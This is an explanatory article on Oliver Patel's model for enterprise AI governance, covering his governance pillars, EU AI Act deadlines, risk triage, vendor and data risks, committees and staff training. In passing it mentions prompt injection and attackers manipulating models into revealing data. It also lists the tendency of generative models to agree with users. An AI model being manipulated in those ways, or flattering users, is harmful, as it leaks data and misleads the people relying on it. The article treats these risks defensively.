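# Oliver Patel's model for building an enterprise AI governance programme

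## Who Oliver Patel is and what he means by AI governance

Enterprise AI governance is the work of deciding how a large organisation may build, buy and use artificial intelligence, and making sure staff follow those decisions. Companies ran AI systems for decades before anyone held a job with that title, largely because the systems stayed with technical teams. After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, ordinary employees could use AI for almost anything. A company with tens of thousands of staff now has to find out which AI it has, identify which uses could do harm, decide who may approve them, and teach everyone else enough to use the rest sensibly.

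Oliver Patel heads enterprise AI governance at the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca and writes a newsletter, *Enterprise AI Governance*. In it he recommends an operating model, meaning the roles, committees and procedures through which an organisation makes decisions about AI. The advice draws on his job but does not describe it, so his recommending something does not prove that AstraZeneca does it. Patel publishes under his own name, marks his talks as personal views, and only occasionally tells interviewers what AstraZeneca does.

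### Career and publications

In *AI Governance in Pharma with Oliver Patel*, an undated interview on the podcast AI Unscripted, Patel traces his interest in AI governance to a master's degree in philosophy and public policy at the London School of Economics. There he studied bioethics, the philosophy of mind and whether a machine could have human levels of consciousness. At the time, AI ethics was a research interest and hardly a career. He spent several years at University College London researching data privacy and public policy, then a couple of years in the UK government working on the arrangements that kept personal data moving between the EU and the UK after Brexit.

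Those arrangements depend on what EU law calls an adequacy decision, a finding that another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely. Without one, a company needs another legal safeguard for its transfers, such as standard contract clauses. According to IAPP's *Oliver Patel, AIGP, CIPP/E*, a speaker biography, Patel led this work as Head of Inbound Data Flows and was later Director of Public Policy at Holistic AI, an AI risk management company. He joined AstraZeneca at the start of 2023. His years in data policy influenced the model, which emphasises what suppliers do with a customer's data and where they send it.

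Patel also teaches students for a certification for AI governance staff run by the IAPP, formerly the International Association of Privacy Professionals. He had taught about 15 groups by February 2026, according to Law What's Next's *AI Governance* (2026), the notes to a podcast discussion. He now sits on the IAPP's board. OECD's *Oliver Patel* lists him as a business member of its Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability, which brings him into contact with policymakers as well as practitioners. These posts show his standing in the profession, but they are not evidence that his model works. Patel is not a disinterested judge of that, because he offers training and speaking engagements on the subject.

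Patel started the newsletter at the end of 2024. In its third issue, *10 AI Governance predictions for 2025*, Patel (2024) thanked more than 850 professionals for subscribing in two weeks. By mid-2026 it had more than 8,000 subscribers, according to ISG's conference biography, *Oliver Patel*. The Road to Accountable AI, a podcast that interviewed him in November 2025, links his following to his acronyms and visual frameworks. These are easy to remember and share with colleagues, but a one-page chart often stops at headings, without specifying which fields to put in a register or what score should trigger a full review.

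Patel's book, *Fundamentals of AI Governance*, might fill some of those gaps. He describes it as a visual guide with more than 150 of his "cheat sheets", and it had a release date of September 2026. Reletter's listing of recent issues of *Enterprise AI Governance* shows that he was still finishing the book in his spare time that spring, and ISG's biography of him still lists it as forthcoming. Its publication is unconfirmed, so the model has to be pieced together from the newsletter, a long set of conference slides and several interviews.

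### Ethics, responsible AI and governance

People in the field often use "AI ethics", "responsible AI" and "AI governance" as if they were one thing. Patel (2026), in *Frontier Challenges in Enterprise AI Governance*, the slides for a talk to information managers on 28 April 2026, pulls them apart into layers:

- AI ethics is the foundation. It is the inquiry into what the right thing to do is when people build or use AI, and different moral theories can give different answers.
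- Responsible AI is a particular set of principles, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, that should lead to ethical outcomes if people keep to them.
- AI governance is the operational layer. It puts those principles, together with the management of AI risk, into practice through policies and processes, both across the organisation and for each AI system or model.

Whether a company should let software screen job applicants at all is a question of ethics. A principle of fairness commits the company to treating applicants without unjustified discrimination. Governance requires someone to describe the system, test it for bias, and get a decision on whether it may go live.

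Applying a principle usually takes judgement, because the right decision depends on the use case, meaning one particular application of AI to one purpose. In the AI Unscripted interview, Patel discusses the principle that people should be able to understand an AI system's output. He considers this critical in recruitment, where he thinks a company would be in a difficult legal position if it passed over models it could explain. For other uses, a company may reasonably prefer a model that works better but is harder to explain.

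In *AI Governance*, Peter Lee (2025), a partner at the law firm Simmons & Simmons, makes a similar but simpler distinction, in which responsible AI supplies the "why" and the "what", and governance the "how". Lee also distinguishes a governance programme from a regulatory compliance programme, a difference that Patel's three definitions leave implicit. A compliance programme exists to meet the duties in specific laws by their deadlines. A governance programme covers the organisation's AI whether or not any AI law applies to it, and includes roles, training, tools and ways of checking that the controls work.

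A compliance programme that covers only AI law does little to stop an employee from pasting a confidential contract into a free chatbot. The employee may break no AI-specific law, but the company has lost control of the document.

Regulatory compliance is only one part of Patel's scheme, which fits Lee's distinction. In a Law What's Next discussion that also included Lee, Patel objected to people dismissing ethical principles as "compliance theatre". He argued that such documents show a workforce of nearly 100,000 what conduct the company expects. That is plausible, though the notes include no measurement of the effect.

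Lee and Patel differ on scope, at least in wording. Lee's governance programme guides all AI use. Patel told AI Unscripted that "AI governance does not and cannot mean governing all AI", because AI is becoming an ordinary part of software and no team could examine every instance. The two statements are compatible if "guiding" means general rules and training for everybody, with individual review kept for the uses that carry real risk. Patel takes roughly this position, which makes how an organisation sorts its use cases much more important than how many it reviews.

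### From five pillars to ten

The closest thing to a public outline of AstraZeneca's programme comes from the same interview. Patel described a framework with five pillars, all meant to turn the company's published AI principles into daily practice:

1. policies and standards for AI;
2. risk assessment of new projects, including steps to reduce the risks found;
3. keeping track of AI activity across the organisation;
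4. following regulation as it changes, and adjusting internal rules to match;
5. training the workforce.

He called the fifth the most important, since he regards governance as a matter of changing how people work.

Patel's April 2026 slides list ten pillars that he now thinks a full programme needs. The longer list is his general recommendation to enterprises, so it does not show that AstraZeneca has added five parts to its own programme.

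| Pillar in the 2026 list | Counterpart in the AstraZeneca five |
|---|---|
| Policies and standards | Policies and standards |
| AI risk assessments | Risk assessment |
| AI inventory and cataloguing | Tracking AI activity |
| Regulatory compliance | Following regulation |
| AI literacy and upskilling | Training |
| Procurement and third-party risk management | None |
| Operating model and oversight | None |
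| Assurance, audit and performance indicators | None |
| Technical guardrails and tooling | None |
| Streamlined digital governance | None |

"None" means only that the item had no pillar of its own. AstraZeneca may well have checked its suppliers as part of risk assessment, for example.

Patel's view of AI governance also covers procurement. In *The PROTECT Framework*, a newsletter issue on data risks, Patel (2025) observes that companies increasingly buy AI instead of building it. Some vendors' terms give them broad rights over customer data, and a vendor that trains a shared model on one client's documents may pass the benefit to that client's competitors. Patel therefore recommends a separate governance route for AI purchases, with vendor checks and template contract terms. He suggests that companies consider forbidding vendors to use their data to train models that other customers will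 use. He is less concerned about training that improves only the buyer's own version.

Guardrails are technical limits or monitors inside an AI tool. A guardrail might scan what employees upload and block certain kinds of data, or filter what the model produces. Guardrails work faster than any reviewer can, which matters once thousands of people use the same tool. Patel writes that no technical control can fully prevent prompt injection, an attack in which someone feeds a model malicious instructions to make it do something it should not. He also wants companies to limit who can access a sensitive system, which data it can see and which actions it can take.

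Streamlined digital governance is meant to reduce the burden that governance places on project teams. A single AI project may need a privacy assessment, a security review and an AI review, each with its own form and queue. In the PROTECT issue, Patel attributes most evasion of these processes to enthusiasm, competing priorities or ignorance of the rules, and rarely to bad intent. He proposes merging processes where possible, automating steps and giving people accessible help. If he is right about the causes, a simpler procedure would lead teams to submit more projects for review than a stricter one would, but he gives no figures on why teams bypass the process.

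The other two additions concern how the programme itself is run. An operating model sets out who makes decisions and who oversees them. Assurance, audit and performance indicators are meant to show whether the controls work, which none of the five pillars covered. The list of pillars does not specify which indicators to use, and a board would learn very little about harm avoided from a count of completed assessments.

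In his slides, Patel says each organisation's version of the ten pillars should depend on its culture, values, jurisdictions, industry, relevant laws, tolerance for risk, experience with AI and uses of it, so a bank and a publisher could both have all ten pillars and run quite different programmes.

### The three reference frameworks

Behind the pillars stand three outside documents that Patel treats as central. Two are voluntary and one is law.

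The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, divides AI risk management into four continuous functions. They are "govern" (responsibilities and rules), "map" (a system's context and possible effects), "measure" (testing and analysing its risks) and "manage" (responding to those risks). The framework describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias under control.

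ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the standing policies and routines an organisation uses to direct its AI work and correct its mistakes. Its themes are leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. It focuses on how the organisation manages its AI work, whereas NIST's framework is mostly a way of thinking about risk. Two of Patel's later pillars bring his list closer to the ISO standard, since the operating model corresponds to leadership and assurance to performance evaluation.

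The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding. It regulates AI according to risk, and Patel divides its subject matter into five categories:

- **Prohibited practices**, among them social scoring, building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- **High-risk systems**, which the law allows under strict conditions. Systems for screening job applicants are an example. Providers must, among other duties, train and test them on representative data.
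- **Systems with transparency duties**, such as chatbots and generators of synthetic images, where people should know that they are dealing with AI.
- **General-purpose AI models**, which can serve many different tasks.
- **General-purpose models with systemic risk**, the most capable of these, which carry extra duties.

The first three categories concern practices and systems, and the last two the models those systems run on, so one product can fall under several categories. For example, a recruitment tool built on a large language model is a high-risk system, and separate obligations apply to the supplier's model.

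The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but they have been postponed. Many stakeholders thought that date unachievable because final technical standards, compliance tools and designated national authorities were still missing, according to Baker Botts' *EU Parliament and Council of EU Provisionally Agree on Amendments to EU AI Act*. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing* reports that the resulting Regulation 2026/1744 was published on 24 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), the regulation took effect on 27 July and the new deadlines for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier deadline is for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI inside products that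 EU safety law already covers.

Other parts of the Act took effect sooner. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", The Next Web, August 2026). Under the provisional agreement summarised by DLA Piper (2026), providers had until 2 December 2026 to introduce ways of marking AI-generated content. A new ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, began to apply the same day ("AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying", European Commission, December 2026).

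The amendment also gives some companies simpler technical documentation and tailored caps on penalties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the newly included companies have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. AstraZeneca has more than 95,000 employees, and for a company of that size the main benefit is more time to comply.

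Keeping up with all this takes a lot of work, and Patel does part of it in public. His *EU AI Act Amendments Cheat Sheet* condenses more than 180 pages of negotiating positions from the three EU institutions into a single graphic. A company that had planned its whole AI programme around August 2026 would have had to redo its schedule a week before the deadline, but a company that wanted a register of its AI and a working review process for its own reasons could have carried on with both.

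## How AI uses are recorded, sorted by risk and reviewed

No team can examine all the AI in a company's software, so Patel wants governance to concentrate on the uses that could do serious harm. In 2025 Patel wrote that the number and pace of new AI initiatives were already straining governance teams, and that their leaders needed to narrow their focus.

Patel adds in his April 2026 slides that avoiding AI can be riskier than using it. This argument has some merit in a drug company. He told AI Unscripted that it takes 10 to 15 years on average to discover and develop a medicine, so a slow review of a useful research tool could delay a treatment. But each use needs its own comparison, because faster drug discovery doesn't justify a more lenient review of software that screens job applicants.

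The argument for proportionality is reasonable, since a team with limited hours has to set priorities. But it does not establish how risky a use must be to need closer review, and it assumes that the company knows about all its uses and can sort them correctly. Even a correct sorting can go out of date, because a use may change purpose after approval or many small risks may add up to a large one.

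### Finding out what exists

To sort its AI uses by risk, an organisation starts with an AI inventory, its record of the AI systems and use cases it builds, buys or uses. Patel makes the inventory one of his ten pillars, but neither his slides nor the interview specifies what an entry should contain. To sort an entry, a reviewer would need to know at least its purpose, owner and supplier, what data goes in and whom the output affects.

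Purpose matters because one system can serve many use cases. A company that records only "chatbot, 40,000 licences" will have no record of a recruiter pasting CVs into it.

It will also miss any AI that staff use without telling anyone. Patel calls employees' use of public AI tools arguably the most severe data risk, because it is easy to do and difficult to prevent. Thousands of these tools exist, many of them free, and even a company with expensive licences may wait for features that consumers already have. University of Edinburgh's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a set of course slides, cites Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used unapproved AI tools. Microsoft has an interest in this finding because it sells AI tools to employers, but Patel also describes such use as ubiquitous.

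Patel proposes training staff, giving them good approved tools, and building monitoring into those tools to track use cases. Part of the inventory could then come from actual use instead of forms. The monitoring would not detect an employee using a free chatbot on their own phone. To discourage that, Patel has to rely on the approved tools being good enough, and the review process easy enough, that people have little reason to go elsewhere.

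So the objection is partly right, but it is not a reason to review every use of AI. A company that tried to do so would have the same blind spot and less time to look into it.

### Triage and assessment

Risk triage is a quick first sorting that decides how much review each use case gets. The aim is to triage AI systems rather than block them, as AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement AI Risk Assessments* puts it. DataIQ's *Navigating AI Risk*, which reports a discussion among data leaders, lists criteria that organisations commonly use:

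- personal data;
- effects on customers;
- dependence on third parties;
- exposure to regulation;
- automated decision-making.

Low-risk uses then go through a lighter process and the others get a deeper review.

Patel gives no scores or thresholds in his slides or in the PROTECT issue. The nearest he comes is his rule that projects should get closer oversight if they involve sensitive personal data, confidential business data or copyrighted material, or if the company shares data with an outside vendor. That suits an article about data risks, but it would be a poor triage test by itself, because an automated decision can harm someone even if it relies on ordinary data.

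He also writes in that issue that all AI projects need a proportionate degree of oversight. This seems to conflict with his view that governance cannot cover all AI, unless a "project" means something a team builds or buys rather than each request to a chatbot. On that reading, every project would get at least a brief review.

Uses flagged as risky during triage go on to an AI risk assessment, a structured review of what could go wrong and how to reduce the risk. Patel's early 2026 newsletter issue *AI Risk Assessments in Practice: Top 12 Templates and Toolkits* opens by describing these assessments as among the most important, challenging and contentious activities in the field, according to Reletter's listing.

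There are good reasons for that description. *RAI Risk Assessment*, from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, warns that assessors may rate risks subjectively, especially for principles that are hard to quantify, and recommends concrete measurements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2025) reports that many organisations also struggle to anticipate all the risks, partly because of general-purpose models. The same model can draft an email, write code and summarise a contract, and each use can go wrong in different ways.

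Assessors usually consider how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The Edinburgh slides give four responses: accept the risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else (such as an insurer) or withdraw from the activity. An AstraZeneca unit that provides process and analytics services to functions such as finance and HR uses probability and severity to decide how much human involvement an AI system needs. Cambridge Service Alliance's *Scaling the Unknown in AstraZeneca* lists the options as a person "in the loop", a person "over the loop" or full automation. Generally, a person in the loop approves individual outputs, while a person over the loop supervises and can step in.

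AstraZeneca has also been merging its separate privacy, security and AI assessments, CDO Magazine reports.

### What reviewers look for

Patel's slides group the risks that enterprises face into ten themes:

1. **Bias and unfair discrimination**, where AI helps to make decisions about people and treats some of them worse.
2. **Lack of transparency and accountability**, as systems become more autonomous and opaque and more of them come from third parties.
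3. **Privacy and data**, because AI systems both consume and generate a great deal of data.
4. **Performance and reliability**, including drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change.
5. **Cyber security**, including attacks that steal data or sabotage a system.
6. **Harmful and toxic content**, which can hurt users and the company's reputation.
7. **Copyright and intellectual property**, in training data, prompts and outputs.
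8. **Workforce and labour market disruption**, such as lost jobs and skill gaps.
9. **Sustainability and environmental impact**, from the energy, water and hardware that AI requires.
10. **Frontier AI safety and emerging risks**, such as catastrophic misuse and unexpected behaviour in the most capable models.

The harms on Patel's list need different kinds of review. A team can test a recruitment tool for bias before it goes live, but it can hardly work out how one meeting assistant affects employment or water consumption, and would probably rate both effects as negligible every time. Such harms build up over hundreds of uses, so a company that takes the list seriously needs to assess some of them for the whole organisation.

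The PROTECT framework covers data in much more detail. Its name is an acronym for seven risks, which overlap with several of the ten themes.

| Data risk | What can go wrong | What Patel recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI tools | Staff give confidential data to a provider that may train on it or keep it indefinitely | Training, approved alternatives and technical limits |
| Rogue internal projects | A team builds or buys AI without legal, privacy or security review | Simpler procedures, with scrutiny that depends on the data |
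| Opportunistic vendors | A supplier uses a customer's data to train models that competitors use | Supplier checks and contract terms |
| Technical attacks | An attacker manipulates a model into revealing data | Several layers of security, adversarial testing and limited access |
| Embedded assistants and agents | An assistant brings up files that the user should never have been able to open | Correct file permissions, and access only to what a task needs |
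| Compliance, copyright and contractual breaches | The company holds data but has no right to use it for AI | Legal review at set points in a project |
| Transfer violations | Personal data crosses a border without the safeguards the law requires | Tracking where data goes and adding safeguards first |

An AI review must also cover what the AI can access, as embedded assistants show. Suppose someone saved a salary spreadsheet years ago in a folder that the whole company could open, and nobody noticed because nobody went looking. An assistant that searches everything its user can access may now include those salaries in an answer. The cause is a bad file permission, but the assistant makes it much more likely that someone will see the salaries.

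### Review before and after a purchase

AI Forum New Zealand points out that many organisations first encounter AI in software they buy. It recommends screening at the procurement stage, even for existing vendors. A supplier may add a generative AI feature to a product the company approved long ago, and the old security review will not have covered it.

Patel wants the contract to specify, before anyone uses the product, what the supplier may do with data. He suggests banning the supplier from training shared models on that data, including prompts, inputs, logs and outputs. A clause that protected only uploaded documents could leave the supplier free to train on the questions staff asked about them.

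International data transfers need their own check, because cloud AI services almost always involve them. The EU's adequacy decision for the United States covers only commercial organisations certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Patel therefore advises companies to verify a US supplier's certification and to use standard contractual clauses if the supplier is not certified. He also tells them to map which suppliers hold their data, where those suppliers process it, and which subcontractors receive it.

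Separately, a Department of Justice rule from January 2025 prohibits or restricts transfers of sensitive US personal data to certain countries, including China and Russia. A global drug company may have to comply with both regimes for one product.

Review continues after the contract is signed. In *How to Govern Externally Provided AI*, Patel argues for moving from paper-based checks on vendors to continuous oversight. He also highlights the risks of building a company's own systems on other firms' foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. If the supplier updates the model, a system that passed its tests may later behave differently, even though the company has changed nothing.

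### Review during development

For AI that a company builds, Patel's slides divide the work into six stages. The PROTECT issue separately asks for legal and compliance review at three points: before a team sources data, before it trains a model, and before it deploys or releases the system. Put together, they give roughly this sequence:

1. **Plan and design.** The team defines the purpose, scope and measures of success, and identifies risks, legal duties and mitigations. The inventory entry and triage fit best here, while changing the plan is still cheap. Legal review follows before anyone obtains data.
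2. **Data and knowledge.** The team collects, cleans and labels what the system needs. Before training starts, reviewers check that the company may use the data for this purpose. Under the EU's data protection law, possession is not enough, and a client's or partner's contract may impose further limits.
3. **Develop and configure.** The team trains, fine-tunes or prompts a model and sets up the rest of the system. Reviewers need to know which model it chose, because that affects how well anyone can explain the results.
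4. **Test and evaluate.** The team tests performance, reliability, safety, robustness and security. The last legal review before release can then draw on actual results.
5. **Deploy and integrate.** The team connects the system to other software and trains its users. Reviewers can check that the mitigations they asked for are in place.
6. **Operate and monitor.** People oversee the system, track its performance, handle incidents and eventually retire it.

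When a company buys a finished product, the supplier has already done most of the first four stages. The buyer has to ask for evidence of that work and repeat the most important tests with its own data.

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* follows a similar order: risk identification and assessment, treatment, monitoring and reporting. *Purpose of the Toolkit*, from the government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), cites changes in AI systems as a reason to manage risk continuously. CSIRO lists one-off assessment as one of the drawbacks of current practice.

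Patel insists on oversight throughout a system's life, together with monitoring that records use cases. This is a reasonable response to the risk that the purpose of a use may change after approval, but it works only if somebody reads the records and can reopen the decision.

In the slides, the PROTECT issue and the AI Unscripted interview, Patel offers no comparable answer on how risk accumulates across tools. Fifty tools may each deserve a low rating and still depend on the same supplier's model, so one fault could affect all fifty. Reviewing each tool individually would not reveal this. A company could find it by periodically checking the whole inventory for shared suppliers, shared data and groups of people affected by many tools.

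### Three uses in one drug company

A hypothetical drug company has three AI proposals: a purchased tool that ranks job applicants' CVs, an assistant that summarises meetings, and an in-house model that predicts which molecules are worth testing. The example and the judgements about it don't come from Patel or AstraZeneca.

Under Patel's rule about data, all three would need closer oversight because they involve personal data, confidential conversations and confidential research. They differ much more in the consequences of wrong output.

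The CV-screening tool needs a full assessment. A biased ranking can keep an applicant from getting a job, and they may never find out why. Reviewers would ask the supplier how the tool performs for different groups, test it on the company's past applications, and check the contract and data transfers. Recruiters would also have to look at some low-ranked candidates, because checking only the top of the list would not reveal whom the tool had wrongly ranked low. After launch, the company would keep comparing selection rates between groups.

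Explainability also matters most here. Besides recruitment, Patel named court decisions as an area where explanation is critical. He distinguishes explainability, the ability to tell a particular audience why a model produced an output, from interpretability, the more technical ability to examine the model's inner workings. In the interview he said that no robust techniques yet existed for deeply explaining large language models and other advanced deep learning models, so a company's choice of model limits what it can explain later.

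Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly supports him. It lets people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation need not fully describe the model's inner workings, but telling someone only that the software ranked them low would hardly be enough.

**The meeting summariser** needs one product review and then standing rules for everyone, with no separate approval for each meeting. Reviewers would check the supplier's terms, the accuracy of the summaries and who can open the transcripts. Patel worries about people reading parts of a discussion they did not attend. He also warns about bots that outside organisations bring to calls. He compares allowing one to uploading the whole conversation to a public AI tool, unless the other organisation can give assurances about its technology.

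Suppose that six months later, a manager starts using the transcripts to rate employees' performance. The software is the same, but the use case is new and falls in an area that the Act lists as high-risk. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties, which are heavier than a user's. The original approval should not cover the new use, and the manager may not know it needs approval.

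For **the drug-discovery model**, the company can reasonably put accuracy ahead of explainability, a trade-off Patel accepts for some uses. If the model recommends a useless molecule, laboratory tests should expose the mistake long before a patient is involved. The company should still review the data carefully, because a research partner's contract may forbid using the partner's results to train a model. The Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. If the company later wanted to use the model to choose patients for a trial, it would have to reassess the model, since errors could then affect people directly.

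### How much of this the EU AI Act requires

AI literacy, risk classification and an inventory have quite different standing under the EU AI Act. Companies sometimes justify this work as legally necessary, and one version of that claim is that all three are built into the Act.

AI literacy had the clearest basis in the EU AI Act as passed in 2024. Article 4 required providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work) to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such measures. Because the law was amended in 2026, a compliance team has to work from the amended Article 4 rather than the 2024 wording.

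Duties under the Act depend on a system's risk category, so a deployer cannot know which rules apply to it without classifying all its AI. However, the Act does not explicitly require deployers to do this. It does require a provider to document its assessment if its system falls in a listed high-risk area but the provider believes it poses no significant risk. The provider must do so before selling the system or putting it into service.

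The claim is weakest for the inventory, because no article of the Act requires a private company to keep an internal record of all its AI. The Act does require providers to register certain high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities that use such systems also have registration duties.

In practice, a large company would struggle to comply without a record of its AI uses. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them, monitor them, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and inform workers before using one at work. A global company cannot do any of this for a recruitment tool that a regional office bought without telling headquarters. The high-risk rules have been postponed, which gives companies more time to find such tools.

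## Who decides: policies, committees and staff

After a company sorts its AI uses by risk, it has to decide which to approve. Patel thinks a committee can't review every use when any employee can create an AI tool in seconds. Many companies would rely on such a committee, made up of senior people from legal, security, data and the business. According to the hosts' summary of the Law What's Next discussion, he argues that this model doesn't scale and that the real work is teaching people to make good decisions on their own.

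### What a committee has time for

Suppose a company has 95,000 employees, and one in 50 proposes a new AI use each month, for a total of 1,900 proposals. A committee that meets for two hours a week and spends 15 minutes on each proposal can review 32 in a four-week month, so it would need more than four and a half years to clear the first month's proposals. Even if only one employee in 1,000 made a proposal each month, the committee would receive 95, about three times as many as it could review.

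About 60 committees could keep up with 1,900 proposals, but they would struggle to decide similar cases consistently, and 15 minutes would still be too short to review a recruitment tool.

However, the same committee can review about one proposal in 60, which may be enough if risk triage picks out the right ones. It can also decide on types of use, so one decision could cover 200 teams that each want an assistant to answer questions from their own manuals. Someone also has to set the triage rules and settle disputes, such as when a sales director wants to launch a product and the security team does not. Patel's argument supports limiting what a committee reviews, but it doesn't show that a company can do without one. He probably doesn't think it can, since oversight is one of his ten pillars.

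### Six degrees of access

How many proposals a company gets depends on what its staff can do with AI. Patel's slides distinguish six degrees of AI democratisation, the spread of AI tools from technical teams to all employees:

1. No access: only technical teams use AI.
2. Basic chat: employees have one approved chatbot with limited features.
3. Multiple tools: employees have several AI products for their own and their team's work.
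4. Customisable tools: employees set up assistants for their own role, with their own instructions and documents.
5. Building and sharing: employees make AI applications with little or no programming, connect them to company data and pass them on to colleagues.
6. Deploying agents: employees create AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions in other software.

Up to the third degree, the company decides how many tools it has, and a committee could review each one, though not everything people do with it. From the fourth degree on, the number depends on the staff. A committee that kept up with a single chatbot may fall behind within weeks if the company turns on a feature that lets staff build their own assistants.

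At the end of 2024, Patel predicted that companies would need "train your own AI" policies, modelled on the rules many already had for employees who bring their own devices to work. He thought non-technical staff would soon train models on their own documents and connect them to email and calendars, so that the models could answer messages and schedule meetings.

A company doesn't have to reach all six degrees, or move all its staff through them together. It could let finance analysts build and share applications while only a trained group deploys agents. CDO Magazine describes AstraZeneca as democratising AI for every employee, but that description doesn't show which degree its staff have reached.

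### Guidance, greenlight and guardrails

For the many uses that never reach a committee, Patel proposes three Gs. Guidance means teaching employees their responsibilities and how everyday use of AI can create serious legal, regulatory or ethical risks. Greenlight means making clear which tools and platforms they may use, with which data sources and in which patterns. Guardrails inside the approved platforms flag risks and track use cases. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026) sets companies a similar aim, to manage the risks without stifling innovation.

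An employee in the hypothetical drug company wants an assistant to answer sales staff's questions about a medicine. She should know from the guidance that the law restricts what a company may claim about its medicines. The greenlight list allows her to use the company's platform and the approved product documents, but not patient records. If she uploads patient records anyway, a guardrail may recognise and block them. She needs a specialist only if she wants to do something the list doesn't cover.

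People still made the decisions here, but earlier, when they chose the platform, wrote the list and configured the guardrail. A mistake in any of these can affect thousands of uses at once, which is a good reason to have a committee check them.

Guardrails are also much better at detecting what data is being used than why. Software can find names and job titles in a spreadsheet, but it may be unable to tell whether the employee is planning a conference or redundancies. The three Gs therefore depend on employees to make the first assessment and notice when an ordinary use has become risky.

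They will do it more reliably if asking for help is easy. *AI governance in practice*, guidance from the law firm Bristows, recommends clear routes for raising concerns, because users may spot bias or wrong outputs before any central team does. The firm also suggests a lighter process for low-risk trials, such as a short internal test with dummy data. The most important limits on these trials cover data, outside sharing, duration and the route into live use.

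### Why Patel calls it change management

Patel thinks that once every employee could use AI, AI governance became a matter of change management, which means getting people to adopt new ways of doing their jobs. He told AI Unscripted that a company can have the best policies and processes and still make no progress if it doesn't win over the relevant people.

A policy can forbid staff from putting patient records into a public chatbot, while an ethics principle such as fairness is more useful in situations the policy's author did not foresee. AstraZeneca published its AI ethics principles in 2021 and was, according to Patel, one of the first pharmaceutical companies to do so.

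Catie Sheret, general counsel at Cambridge University Press & Assessment, argued in the Law What's Next discussion that international frameworks provide only a basic structure. Each organisation has to work out what AI ethics means for it. At Cambridge the main concern is intellectual property in content, and at AstraZeneca it is medical ethics. Lee said that in a well-designed programme one can trace how the board's purpose shapes the tools people use. This would be a decent way to test a set of principles, since some may not have changed any tool, permission or training course.

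Patel also wants support from senior leaders and technical teams. Senior leaders have to sponsor the programme so that it gets what it needs. Technical teams are perhaps more important, he says, because they build and deploy the models and often have little contact with governance staff. He doesn't expect governance staff to code, but they should speak the language of data science and know what developers are working on and how a new control would affect them. A reviewer who can't tell a retrained model from a chatbot given a page of instructions will probably ask for the wrong tests.

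AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use AI competently and recognise its risks, matters most in this scheme because employees make so many of the decisions. In his 2024 predictions, Patel wrote that it has to go beyond generic company training. His slides suggest some of what it would cover by listing flaws in generative AI that he thinks the wider workforce has a limited understanding of: models make things up, give different answers to the same question, tend to agree with the user and lose track of context. He also refers to a framework of four layers of AI literacy, but doesn't say what the layers are in either the slides or the 2024 predictions.

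Change management can improve what most employees do, but it is limited as a means of control because one careless employee can still leak a file. It can also lead managers to misread resistance. Patel told AI Unscripted that when companies drop generative AI because they see no benefit, they have more of a people problem than a technology problem. He will sometimes be right, but staff may also reject a tool because it gives bad answers, and managers who blame every rejection on attitude would never find that out.

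### Bans, and the risk of not using AI

Patel's 2026 newsletter issue *Banning AI is not an effective AI policy*, listed on Reletter, is about organisations that respond to AI with severe or disproportionate restrictions, up to outright bans. A company might prefer a ban if some staff will misuse AI whatever training they get. Patel's position that bans are ineffective fits his view that it is difficult to prevent staff from using public AI tools.

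DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* argues that banning AI leads employees to use it in secret, and that an employee can leak confidential information just by uploading a screenshot from a personal device. DNV has a commercial interest in cyber security, but the point about screenshots is hard to dispute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why Shadow AI Is the Next Big Governance Challenge for CISOs*, which mentions Samsung's reported ban in 2023, adds that unapproved AI use may leave no trace on any company system. A company with a ban could therefore lose data without knowing it.

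A defender of bans can answer that imperfect enforcement is no reason to drop a rule. Companies forbid insider dealing and password sharing without expecting to catch every case, because the rules deter many people and give grounds for disciplining those who break them. Microsoft's research on UK employees shows that unapproved AI use is common, but not whether it would be more common under a ban or with a good approved tool.

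The case against a ban depends largely on what the ban covers, and is strongest where a company forbids all AI use and offers staff no alternative. Taggart Tech's *GenAI* compares three software projects. Zig refuses all material generated by large language models, Rust has a firm but partial ban, and systemd accepts such material if it meets certain standards. A company could likewise forbid AI-written text in its safety reports to regulators and check those reports, which is far easier than finding out what 95,000 people type into their phones. Patel's greenlight is also a partial ban, since a list of approved tools excludes all others.

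Patel also argues that failing to get the most out of AI could be one of the greatest risks a company faces. Delay does cause harm, as the long development time of medicines shows. Unlike a data leak, though, a decision to wait can often be reversed a year later. The harms may also fall on different people. Going without CV-screening software mainly hurts the drug company, while using a bad tool mainly hurts applicants.

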